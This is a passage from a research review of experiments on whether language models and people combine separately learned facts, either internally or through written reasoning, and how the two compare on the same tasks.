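The model doesn't necessarily use an answer just because it can be read early. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the model's state with those from a run where they had added noise to the starting name. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few words of the question did more harm than disrupting them at the starting name, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the more capable model, disrupting them at the last words did much less harm than at the name. The early answer may therefore matter a good deal in GPT-J but much less in Llama 3 8B.

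The finding shows that some correct answers to long questions don't come from a strict sequence of hops. It conflicts with the Claude results less than it may seem to, because most of those results concern two-hop questions, where Liu and colleagues also found the usual order. They didn't test any model larger than 8 billion parameters, so larger models may handle four-hop questions differently.

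### Hidden steps in filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots after the question, help some models answer without writing out their steps, but test scores alone couldn't show what the models do with them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" It rose only from 21% to 24% when the model had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Kimi's accuracy on those sums rose from 27% to 36%.

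The two lookups in these sums are independent, as in the laptop question. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens and found the first number mostly at the first few filler tokens and the second number at later ones. When DeepSeek answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. So the filler gives the model extra places to hold and process the numbers.

When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable inside the model, but the correct sum was not. The missing sum is unsurprising, since the model was about to give a different one. But the presence of both numbers means that the model had recalled the facts and then failed to combine them, which is the compositionality gap.

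To test whether the models use what the lens finds, Brauer and colleagues transferred the information stored at the filler tokens from one question to a second. For example, both questions might add 93, but to different people's ages at death. In DeepSeek, with 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In a similar test with a system of equations, the transfer changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but produced the first question's answer in only 6%.

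The models may use the filler more often than these low rates suggest, because the original question was still in the prompt and the model could recall the original fact again from there. Information about each number influences the answer mainly from the positions where the lens detects that number. In sums of two facts, transferring only the 12 positions where the first number was most often readable had 93% of the effect of transferring all the filler, while transferring only the other positions had about a sixth of the effect.

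Brauer and colleagues also asked how much of the hidden reasoning someone could recover without knowing the correct intermediate results in advance. For each question, they collected the 50 tokens that stood out most at the filler positions. When the model had answered correctly, the intermediate results were among the top two candidates in 35–85% of cases, depending on the model and task. Another language model that interpreted the list identified them in 82–94% of cases.

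The higher figures partly reflect the second model's own knowledge. On questions that add two facts, it still named both correct numbers in 39% of DeepSeek's cases and 28% of Kimi's after the researchers replaced those numbers in the list with random ones. Presumably the list still contained a word such as "tungsten", and the second model supplied the atomic number itself. The results without a second model therefore better measure how often the intermediate results are directly readable.

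### How often the third condition holds

The third condition for chaining is that the system forms the intermediate result and uses it. The experiments with Texas and the spider show that the models met this condition more convincingly than any test score could, because each experiment changed only the intermediate concept and the model then gave the specific answer that chaining predicts. This is strong evidence that large language models sometimes chain facts without writing out the steps.

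The share of cases is much less certain. The best estimate for two-hop questions is the 54–70% of trials in which exchanging the intermediate concept changed a Claude model's answer as predicted. The test used only 50 questions, so the true rate for Sonnet 4.5 on similar questions could plausibly be from about 55% to 80%. These questions had well-known intermediate concepts, and without the exchange the model answered nearly all of them correctly. The rate could be quite different for the obscure combinations in SOCRATES, where models often failed even though they could recall both facts.

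An exchange can fail even when the model chains the facts, because the lens captures a concept imperfectly, the exchange may be too weak, or the model may not know the fact that the replacement requires. These problems would make the measured rate too low. An exchange can also succeed even if the model didn't rely only on the intermediate concept before anyone intervened. In the Dallas example, a direct link supported the same answer. The rate is therefore a better measure of how often the second step can follow a changed first step than of the share of answers that come from chaining alone.

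The results also depend on the type of question, so no single percentage can describe every case. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a readable intermediate result in Llama 3 for some kinds of question but not for others. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that longer chains give models more opportunity to answer without following the steps in order.

None of these studies tested the laptop question directly by replacing a person's dates and then asking what that person could have used. The closest evidence comes from the sums of two facts, which show that a model can hold two separately recalled numbers and use them to reach an answer. The basic Jacobian lens would be poorly suited to an experiment that replaced dates, because it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which a date such as 322 BC does not, and it worked least well when exchanging number words.

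## Chaining in written reasoning

A model that writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it names the capital can read "Texas" as part of its input. It then only has to recall the capital of Texas, which takes one step. The model can't run out of layers between the two lookups, and it doesn't matter which layers store the second fact. This would explain why GPT-4o did so much better on SOCRATES when it wrote out its steps.

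### Why text leaves gaps that steps can bridge

Writing out steps can help a model even though it adds no new information about the world. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) attribute this benefit to the fact that most documents cover a few closely related things. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France usually doesn't describe the capital's climate. A model trained on such pages learns both links well but learns little about how France relates to the climate of its capital. It can connect them by first writing that the capital of France is Paris.

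Suppose a learner has often seen A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. If A reveals nothing about C beyond what B already reveals, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. For example, let A be heavy overnight rain, B the state of a football pitch and C a cancelled match. Weather records show that heavy rain leaves a pitch waterlogged 80% of the time. Match reports show that clubs cancel 90% of matches on waterlogged pitches and 5% on others. The chance of a cancellation after heavy rain is then

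(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.73.

A learner that doesn't reason through the state of the pitch can only use the overall rate at which clubs cancel matches. That rate is about 25% if heavy rain falls on one night in five and pitches are waterlogged after 10% of other nights. In the Dallas example, Dallas is certainly in Texas, so the sum has only one term, the probability of Austin given Texas.

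Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on ten artificial networks, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and influenced one another. They trained a small transformer on a million samples from each network. Each sample listed the values of a few variables close together in the network. In each network, they also chose 25 pairs of variables that strongly predicted each other but weren't directly linked, and never included both members of a pair in the same sample. After training, they gave the model the value of one member and had it estimate the probability of the other's value.

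The model's estimates were much more accurate when it first wrote values for intermediate variables. It did about as well when it chose those variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Writing values for irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit can't come just from the extra computation that more text allows, as it may with filler tokens.

Written steps made little difference when each sample listed nearly all the variables. They also didn't help when the researchers grouped variables according to a different network. The variables in a sample then had little influence on each other, so the model learned no reliable links to chain. For strongly related pairs that had appeared together in training on local groups, the model gave nearly perfect estimates without written steps.

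The question of whether Aristotle used a laptop fits this account well. Texts about each give dates, but few texts mention both. A model that writes out the two dates puts them together in one text. The experiment doesn't cover the rule that turns the dates into an answer, because its variables have no order in time.

### Invented concepts and explicit rules

Even if written steps help on average, a model may write a sound argument for an answer it reached some other way. Saparov and He (2022) studied the arguments themselves in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. They built PrOntoQA, a program that generates true-or-false questions together with the facts and rules needed to answer them. In one example, the model is told that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that carnivores are not herbivorous, and must decide whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. Some versions use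 rules that are false in the real world, and others use invented concepts, so the model can't rely on remembering the answer. The questions also include irrelevant rules to make guessing harder.

Saparov and He took the reasoning written by GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, converted each sentence into formal logic, and checked whether it followed from the earlier ones. Most individual steps were valid, even when the concepts were invented. The models had more trouble choosing between valid steps. After concluding that Fae is a carnivore, for example, a model might add that Fae is a mammal, which is true but doesn't help, and then never return to the question. This happened much less often when the rules matched the real world, so knowledge from pretraining seems to have helped the models choose.

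In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested newer models on up to 300 of these questions, which needed one to three steps. They used the hardest version, with false rules and irrelevant statements. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the share of correct answers for which the model had written every necessary step.

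| Model | Instructions | Correct (%) | Every step written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Question only | 83 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Think step by step | 75 | 92 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | One worked example | 94 | 95 |
| o3 (2025) | Question only | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Question only | 99 | 100 |

The near-perfect scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overturned McGinness and Baumgartner's conclusion in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) that progress in reasoning had stalled. Their paper covered only models from 2023 and 2024. The two newer models can write complete chains from rules that contradict what they learned in pretraining, so they aren't just repeating familiar facts.

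A complete written chain doesn't prove that the chain produced the answer. When GPT-4 was given only the question, it usually wrote just "True" or "False", and it was still right far more often than chance. It did worse when told to think step by step. Some of the correct answers it gave with written steps may therefore be ones it would have given without them.

### When the combination itself is new

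Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from training and fails when a question departs from them. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. "Shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each question requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final one.

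The models made no mistakes on combinations they had practised. But when they had practised every combination except rotating twice, they wrote the correct steps for every question about rotating twice and still got only 0.01% of the final answers right. In another test, models that had practised only shifting and then rotating had to rotate and then shift. Their written steps were all wrong, but their answers were all correct. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, since APPLE becomes CCYRN either way.

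Zhao and colleagues see these mismatches as evidence of pattern matching, but both results could also come from models that use what they have written. In the first test, the models seem to have rotated the string correctly and then applied the wrong operation to it, as in a combination they had practised. In the second, they seem to have followed the practised order, which happens to give the same answer. If so, the models hadn't learned to follow the instructions for a new combination, but their answers may still have depended on the intermediate string.

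The models also failed when the strings were a letter longer or shorter than in training, or when a question needed a number of steps absent from the training data. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

These failures may not generalise to all written reasoning. Two operations allow only four ordered pairs, so the models had little reason to learn a general way of combining operations. They also learned the missing combination quickly from fine-tuning data in which it made up only about 0.015% of the examples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings lack the richness of natural language, and that they can't measure how far a question departs from a commercial model's undisclosed training data. This makes their explanation hard to test on commercial models, because any success might mean that the question was close to something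 in training.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a model's expected error on new questions can't exceed its training error by more than an amount that grows with how much the new questions differ from the training questions. A model may do much better than this limit. When a combination never appears in training, the limit is higher than the largest possible error, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model will fail.

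It also matters what is new about a question. Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models used written steps to combine invented facts that had never appeared together in training, but their training had included questions of the same form about other people. The laptop question is more like those questions, because models' training data contains many comparisons of dates, even if none compares these two.

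### Learning to combine through reinforcement

Developers now train many models to reason in writing through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. The study used 25 functions that change a string, for example by removing its vowels or reversing it, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16".

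The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function on its own. They then divided the functions into two groups and trained the model on problems that combined functions from one group, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. The test problems combined functions from the other group, which the model had only used alone. The table compares this method with two other kinds of training.

| Second stage of training | Two functions correct (%) | Three functions correct (%) |
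|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64 | 27 |

The last model also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, although it had been trained on problems with no more than two. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' models, it had evidently learned something about combining functions in general.

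The models' mistakes also changed after reinforcement learning on combinations. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the models' answers to three-function problems. Before this training, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for example by working through only one function. Afterwards none did, and the most common mistake was applying a single function incorrectly.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target number. Training on combined string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had not first learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

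Other studies have also found that practising skills separately isn't enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but rarely solved problems that required both. Practising combinations helps more. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems chained in pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice with combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

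Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only extend it. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports Yuan and colleagues, reporting that models learned to solve problems that they had rarely solved before training, even when given many more attempts. But Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that the ability came from a few worked examples of problems that no shortcut could solve, and that reinforcement learning didn't extend it to longer combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with three to five parts had no effect unless the model had already seen worked two-part examples.

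The difference may depend on how often a model succeeds at the start, since reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if every attempt fails. Yuan and colleagues began with only two functions. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) began with four, and accuracy stayed below 3%. Fine-tuning on combined examples first brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

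### Changing a written step

None of these scores shows that a model's answer depends on the steps it wrote. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* by changing the steps. Their prompts listed facts relating invented names to one another and asked questions that took two to six hops. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the result of each hop and then the answer. The researchers replaced one of these results with a different name and let the model continue. The facts in the prompt determined which new answer should follow, much as replacing Texas with California should lead to Sacramento.

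Qwen3-4B gave the predicted new answer in 88% of cases. The researchers also patched the model's internal state at the written name without changing the text, using a state from a run in which the model had written the other name. This produced the predicted answer in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when they patched the same state into a random position. Patching the fact in the prompt itself succeeded 83% of the time, so 77% is close to the most this method could be expected to achieve.

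Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text exaggerates how much the model relies on its written steps, because the model may just be rereading the altered text. But written steps are supposed to help because the model can reread them. Patching may also understate this reliance, since the original name stays in the text and the model can still use it in the layers below the patched one. Either figure is good evidence that Qwen3-4B usually worked from what it had written.

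The smaller model relied on its steps less. Patching changed its answer as predicted in 68% of cases on two-hop questions but only 30% on six-hop questions. The researchers could test only runs in which a model answered correctly in the right format, which were fewer than half of this model's runs.

The models probably needed their written steps to answer these questions. They couldn't remember the answers because the names were invented, and such small models would probably struggle to follow six hops without writing. By contrast, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that in longer reasoning on ordinary problems, removing or altering a single step rarely mattered. The researchers explain that reasoning chains are repetitive, so a model can recover what it needs from other steps. An answer may therefore depend on the chain as a whole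 even if removing one step doesn't change it.

### From written chains to immediate answers

The case for chaining is strong when a model writes its steps and can't easily answer without them. Models can combine facts and functions they were given only separately, and changing a written result usually changes the answer as expected if the model is chaining. No experiment covered here shows both, because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put their facts in the prompt, while Balesni and colleagues trained models on theirs but didn't alter the written steps.

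The case is much weaker for the laptop question, which current models can answer at once. If a model's "no" is already determined before it writes anything, as Cox and colleagues' results suggest, the dates it writes may not affect the answer. GPT-3's dates may have affected its answer more, since it wrote that Aristotle died in 2000 and then concluded that he used a laptop. But that is one sampled answer, and nobody tested whether changing the date would change it.

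Success with written steps is also weak evidence of how a model answers without them, because writing "Texas" removes the obstacles that the model faces when it has to chain internally. Balesni and colleagues' models could chain facts when they wrote out the steps, but not when they had to answer without them. A model that answers without steps may also use a method that its written explanation doesn't mention, as GPT-4 may have done when it answered only "True" or "False".

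## People and models compared on the same tasks

Most experiments have tested either people or models, with different material for each, so their scores are weak evidence of whether people and models combine facts in the same way. A few studies have tested both on the same questions. These studies are relevant to a debate that began in the 1980s about whether a system without built-in rules can reason as people do.

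### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observe that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this *systematicity*. Systematicity would be a mystery if people learned a language as tourists learn a phrase book, because a tourist can memorise one phrase without learning any other. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the thoughts these sentences express must consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that the mind has processes that apply to anything arranged in the same way.

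They argue that inference is systematic too. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing both times. Two merely similar relations wouldn't guarantee the conclusion. We also don't meet people who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence that lists him among two or four people who went, but not from one that lists him among three.

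Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed their argument at neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. They argued that nothing in this design ensures that a network with one ability also has related ones, so networks should have arbitrary gaps that people lack. If they are right, a person who can work out that Aristotle never used a laptop can also work out that Plato never used a telephone, as long as the person knows the dates.

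Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, present the argument as a dilemma. Either a network isn't systematic, and so fails as a model of people, or it is systematic only because it carries out a system of rules, and so offers no new theory of the mind. They also describe two replies. David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that the first half would wrongly apply even to networks that carry out a system of rules. Robert Hadley added in 1997 that a programmer can also write a rule-based system that isn't fully systematic. If both are right, researchers can't tell from a system's design whether it is systematic, and have to test it.

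The philosopher Gareth Evans had suggested such a test in 1985. A language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 simple sentences, which a speaker could have learned as 100 separate items. To find out whether the speaker did, we teach them one sentence containing a new name. A speaker who knows the individual names and predicates should then understand the new name with the other nine predicates.

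Zhang and colleagues' standard transformers failed a similar test, because they could almost never use an isolated fact as the second hop of a question. Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted this kind of gap, but it shrank greatly in looped models, so it isn't a limit on neural networks in general.

### Analogy and flexible patterns instead of rules

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, doubt that people's use of language follows such rules. They argue that speakers combine *constructions*, which are learned pairings of a form with a use. A construction can be a single word, an idiom or a pattern with open slots, such as "X is the new Y". People easily understand "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense, despite having the same grammar. A rule with variables would accept any noun in either slot, whereas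 the words that fit a construction's slots depend on meaning, context and how people have used the pattern before.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's central example is "brown cow", which describes something that is both brown and a cow. Weissweiler and colleagues reply that green tea is more yellow than green and that red hair is closer to orange. People mostly agree on what new phrases mean, but they also agree on what someone is pointing at without using a general rule to work it out. So agreement about what new phrases mean doesn't prove that people use rules to understand them.

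On this view, a model that fails a test of strict rules may be behaving as a person would. Weissweiler and colleagues apply this to the reversal curse, the failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B". Everyday sentences often change their meaning when reversed. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "a physical illness is the same as a mental illness". Training on such sentences gives a model less evidence that "is" works in both directions.

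Their case is convincing for the meanings of phrases but weaker for chaining facts. They accept that mathematics, logic and programming need rules, and allow that some constructions behave almost like rules. "Earlier than" seems to be one, since it works the same way for any two dates. Their paper also reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) tested whether people could answer questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" by analogy alone. A person could combine the meanings of the two words, or could reason that a counterfeit watch is still a watch and that scarves are accessories like watches. In earlier work, the researchers had collected people's ratings, on a five-point scale, for 798 adjective-noun pairs. Of these, 180 never appeared in a large collection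 of web text, so most people and models have probably never seen them.

Ross and colleagues wrote a program that stored people's ratings for 279 common pairs and predicted the rest from up to five similar pairs. They scored how far predictions differed from people's ratings, with 0 meaning no difference. On the unfamiliar pairs, the program's best score was 0.25, while Llama 3 70B, a larger Llama model than the one in earlier experiments, scored 0.17. The program and Llama also tended to go wrong on different pairs, so this kind of analogy doesn't explain Llama's answers well. But the program stored few pairs and might have done better with more.

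The researchers therefore also asked people to use analogy. They analysed answers from 143 people about 96 pairs. Participants found an analogy 56% of the time, and nobody found one for "fake impression". When they found one, their ratings usually resembled those of people who had received no instructions. The main exceptions were "homemade money" and "homemade currency". Homemade cookies are still cookies, so by analogy homemade money is still money, but people who received no instructions mostly said that it isn't.

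Ross and colleagues conclude that analogy can account for a large share of new combinations but not all of them, and that people and Llama probably also combine the meanings of the words. For example, the answer for "homemade money" depends on knowing what makes something money. The evidence is thin, though. At most 12 people rated each pair, no pair showed a statistically significant difference, and the researchers deliberately chose some nouns for which "homemade" would mislead. Combining two meanings also differs from chaining two facts, although analogy is a rival explanation for both.

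### Learning the same new facts

Han and McClelland (2025) tested chaining more closely in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*. They taught people and models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. The learners saw only statements about the four neighbouring pairs, such as that Lincoln is better than Einstein, and judged each true or false. The two names in each pair always came in the same order. The test then covered all ten pairs in both orders. It included reversed statements, such as that Einstein is worse than Lincoln, and statements about people who were not neighbours in the ranking, which required combining at least two learned facts.

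The human participants went through the statements twenty times, with feedback after each answer. Of the 72 participants, 54 learned the statements well enough for the researchers to include their test results. Han and McClelland fine-tuned three open models with 67 to 70 billion parameters on the same statements for 75 passes. The table shows average accuracy on the whole test. Einstein came above Elvis Presley in half of the rankings, as most people would expect, and below him in the other half.

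| Learner | Einstein above Presley (%) | Presley above Einstein (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 86 |
| Fine-tuned models | 79 | 73 |

People and models differed more on some kinds of statement than they did on average. People did well on every kind. The models remembered the statements they had studied better than people did, but scored at chance on the reversed ones. Their scores on statements about names two or three places apart in the ranking fell between these two scores. They did better on names at the top and bottom of the ranking, perhaps because a name that always wins or always loses is easy to learn.

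The result is also evidence against attributing the reversal curse to how everyday sentences work. In ordinary English, "A is better than B" can be reversed to "B is worse than A". People treated the phrases as reversible in this way, but the fine-tuned models did not.

The comparison favours people in several ways. Participants could rehearse what they had learned and take as long as they liked to answer, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. The fine-tuned models learned only through changes to their weights and answered "true" or "false" without writing any steps. The models also saw each fact in very few wordings. Berglund and colleagues had found that a fine-tuned model needed varied wordings before it could use a description it had learned, so the models' failure on reversed statements is unsurprising. The researchers also excluded the quarter of participants who hadn't learned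 the statements, whereas every fine-tuned model learned them perfectly.

Putting the studied statements in the prompt removes some of these disadvantages. The models then learned faster than people, passing 90% on the studied statements within two repetitions, while people needed ten and fine-tuned models needed 35. They also did better on the test than fine-tuned models, but worse than people, even when they wrote out their reasoning. The expected order of Einstein and Presley still influenced the models' answers about people who were not neighbours.

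To find out what people had done differently, Han and McClelland gave them a questionnaire after the test. Of the 54 participants, 37 said they had kept a full ranking in mind while answering. These 37 scored about ten percentage points higher than the others. They also took about the same time on every kind of statement, while the others took longer on reversed statements and on those that required combining facts.

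The rankers had therefore probably combined the facts before the test question appeared, and only had to read the answer off their list. The others seem to have recalled separate facts and joined them when asked. Memory researchers have tried to detect this difference between merging and chaining in the brain. People's advantage on this task thus came partly from reorganising what they had learned, which made chaining unnecessary.

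Llama 3.1 70B could use the same shortcut when the prompt supplied it. Given the ranking as a single line, it answered almost perfectly, and its written reasoning was about equally long for every question. When the prompt gave only the statements needed for each question, the model did about as well as people but wrote more for questions that required more links. It could evidently chain the facts in writing, but it had more trouble picking out the right statements from a long prompt, and it didn't produce the ranking by itself. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may organise the material better.

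### Equal scores with different methods

Two learners can get the same score by different methods. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared how people and language models learned what an invented adjective such as "wudsy" means. Learners were given small groups of coloured shapes, as pictures for people and as written descriptions for models. They judged which shapes were wudsy and then found out the right answers. The study used 112 rules for what the word meant. Some concerned only the object itself, such as being blue or small but not both, and others also depended on the rest of the group, such as being the only blue object. About 22 people saw each list of objects.

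On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 99% of the time on the simpler rules, compared with 93% for people. On the rules about the whole group, GPT-4 scored 74% and people scored 79%. Gemma 7B, a much smaller open model from Google, scored within one percentage point of people on the group rules and higher than people on the simpler ones.

Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was following. Its stated rule matched its own answers about 96% of the time, but often differed from the real rule. For instance, when the real rule was that wudsy objects are blue or green, GPT-4's final rule included green objects of any shape but only blue triangles and rectangles. This left out blue circles but fit 95% of the objects it had seen. Its final stated rule was equivalent to the real one for 44% of the simpler rules and none of the others. GPT-4 seems to have built lists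 of features that happened to fit, especially for the harder rules. People may do this too, but their descriptions in the original experiment were too vague to compare.

People and models can also succeed on different parts of a task. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) used descriptions such as "Amber's parent's friend". The prompt listed who was whose friend, enemy, parent or child among six people and included one worked example. The learner had to name the person described in one version of this *Personal Relation Task*, and write the description as a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)), in the other.

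The researchers analysed answers from 32 people, who saw only descriptions with two relations. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3-mini, also answered questions with three, four and five relations.

| Learner | Naming the person (%) | Writing the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, two relations | 83 | 71 |
| Models, two to five relations | 80 | 95 |

The rows don't cover the same questions, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared people and models on descriptions with two relations. Evelo and colleagues suggest that people are better at working out who a description refers to because they learn language while dealing with real people and things, whereas models learn from text alone.

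A simpler explanation is that only one of the two tasks requires chaining. Naming the person requires finding Amber's parent and then that parent's friend, but the learner can write the formula in English by rearranging the words, without looking at the list. The models' best result is therefore weak evidence about whether they can chain. Much of people's difficulty with the formulas also came from the notation. Half of the questions replaced the names and relations with arbitrary letters, and people wrote only 53% of the formulas correctly on those questions. They did about equally well on both tasks when the questions used ordinary words.

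People and models are closer at naming the person than the contrast suggests. Models averaged 93% across both tasks with two relations and 82% with five, so longer descriptions made them less reliable. Training a model to reason in writing seemed to help. A version of Qwen2.5 32B trained this way had a much smaller gap between the two tasks than the ordinary version, but that is only one pair of models.

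### Shared errors

Errors on the same questions are better evidence of a similarity between people and models than equal success rates. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for shared errors in three kinds of logical problem in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022, later published in *PNAS Nexus*). They wrote new problems that the models couldn't have seen before and gave them to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5.

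In the easiest problems, people and models had to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." The correct ending is "seas are smaller than puddles", even though that is false in the real world. People and models both did well, and whether the correct ending was believable had no detectable effect on accuracy.

Beliefs mattered much more in syllogisms, where people and models judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. Suppose all students read, and some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write them might not be students. But the conclusion is believable, and many people accept the argument. Fewer accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. People and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one.

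The third problem was the *Wason selection task*. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, but people often choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do better when the same logic appears in a familiar rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Lampinen and colleagues' participants also found realistic rules easier, though their overall accuracy was no better than chance. The models also tended to do better with realistic rules, and they were generally more accurate than people.

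In the two easier tasks, problems that people often got wrong also tended to be harder for the models, even among problems with equally believable answers. How strongly a model favoured one answer was related to how long people took to respond.

These results count against the strict form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, which predicts that people should handle inferences of the same logical form about equally well. But defenders of mental rules can reply, as Loo and colleagues explain, that people may have the rules and still make mistakes because their attention is limited or they understand the question differently. Defenders can say the same about models. So when people and models make the same error, it doesn't show whether they lack a general rule or have one that something else overrides.

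In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that also found effects of belief in language models. However, the models Lampinen and colleagues tested are now old. Newer models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely make mistakes when they reason in writing from rules that contradict known facts, so the effect may now matter mainly when a model answers without first reasoning in writing.

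### Signs of a shared process

Russin and colleagues looked beyond errors for signs of how people and models reach their answers. They contrast two ways of comparing things. Most people know at once that windmills are larger than toasters, because they have a rough idea of where each belongs on a scale of size. But if they learn that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, they may have to go through the links one at a time to compare Leo with Zoe.

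Distance should have opposite effects under the two methods. Comparing positions on a familiar scale should be easier when the items are far apart, because a small error in either position won't change the answer. Following links should be harder when the items are far apart, because there are more links and so more chances to go wrong.

Forty people learned the order of seven items from feedback. The researchers then tested them on those items without showing any useful relations, and on new items with the relations between neighbours shown on the screen. People were more accurate on the familiar items when the items were further apart in the order, but on the new items they became less accurate and much slower as the distance increased.

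Language models showed the same reversal. The familiar scales used facts that models know from pretraining, such as which of two countries has more people. The new scale used relations between people's heights, which were given in the prompt. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance on the familiar scales and fell with distance on the new one. When the models could write out their reasoning, 18 of 19 needed more reasoning for longer distances on the new scale.

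This is the best evidence from these studies that people and models share a process, because it is hard to see why accuracy would depend on distance in opposite ways if both kinds of question were answered by the same method. The evidence is still indirect, because response times and written reasoning are different measures, and people learned their familiar order during the experiment, while the models learned theirs from large amounts of text.

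The two methods may also explain the effects of belief. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on many orderings, one of which appeared far more often than the rest. When the prompt reversed that ordering and the model had to answer at once, it usually followed the familiar order. When it wrote out enough steps before answering, it followed the prompt. A person who accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable may similarly be answering from what they already know before working through the premises.

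Aristotle and the laptop are both familiar and far apart in time. If people and models place them on a rough timeline, "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" should be easy, and "Could Aristotle have visited the Colosseum?" should be harder, since the Colosseum opened about 400 years after his death. However, the same difference would appear if they judged whether the two things seem to belong together, since a Greek philosopher has more in common with an ancient arena than with a laptop.

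## Experiments that can tell chaining from pattern matching

Every explanation predicts a "no" to the question about Aristotle and the laptop. The table shows six tests for which the explanations predict different results. Its last column covers a learner that has learned which kinds of people could have used which kinds of objects, without storing any dates.

| Test | Chaining | Remembered answer | Word association or plausibility | One relation without dates |
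|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss, such as Lincoln and the fax | Whatever the learner's own dates imply | Correct if the learner has met the answer | "No" | "No" |
| Invented person and device | Correct | Guess | Guess | Guess |
| Change to one date | New answer if the order changes | Old answer | Old answer | Old answer |
| Swap of a date inside a model | Answer that fits the new date | Old answer | Old answer | Old answer |
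| Extra facts about the person | Slower | Slower | Same speed or faster | Same speed |
| Tracing to training documents | Texts giving each date | Texts stating the answer | Texts mentioning both items or similar pairs | Texts about similar pairs |

### Near misses

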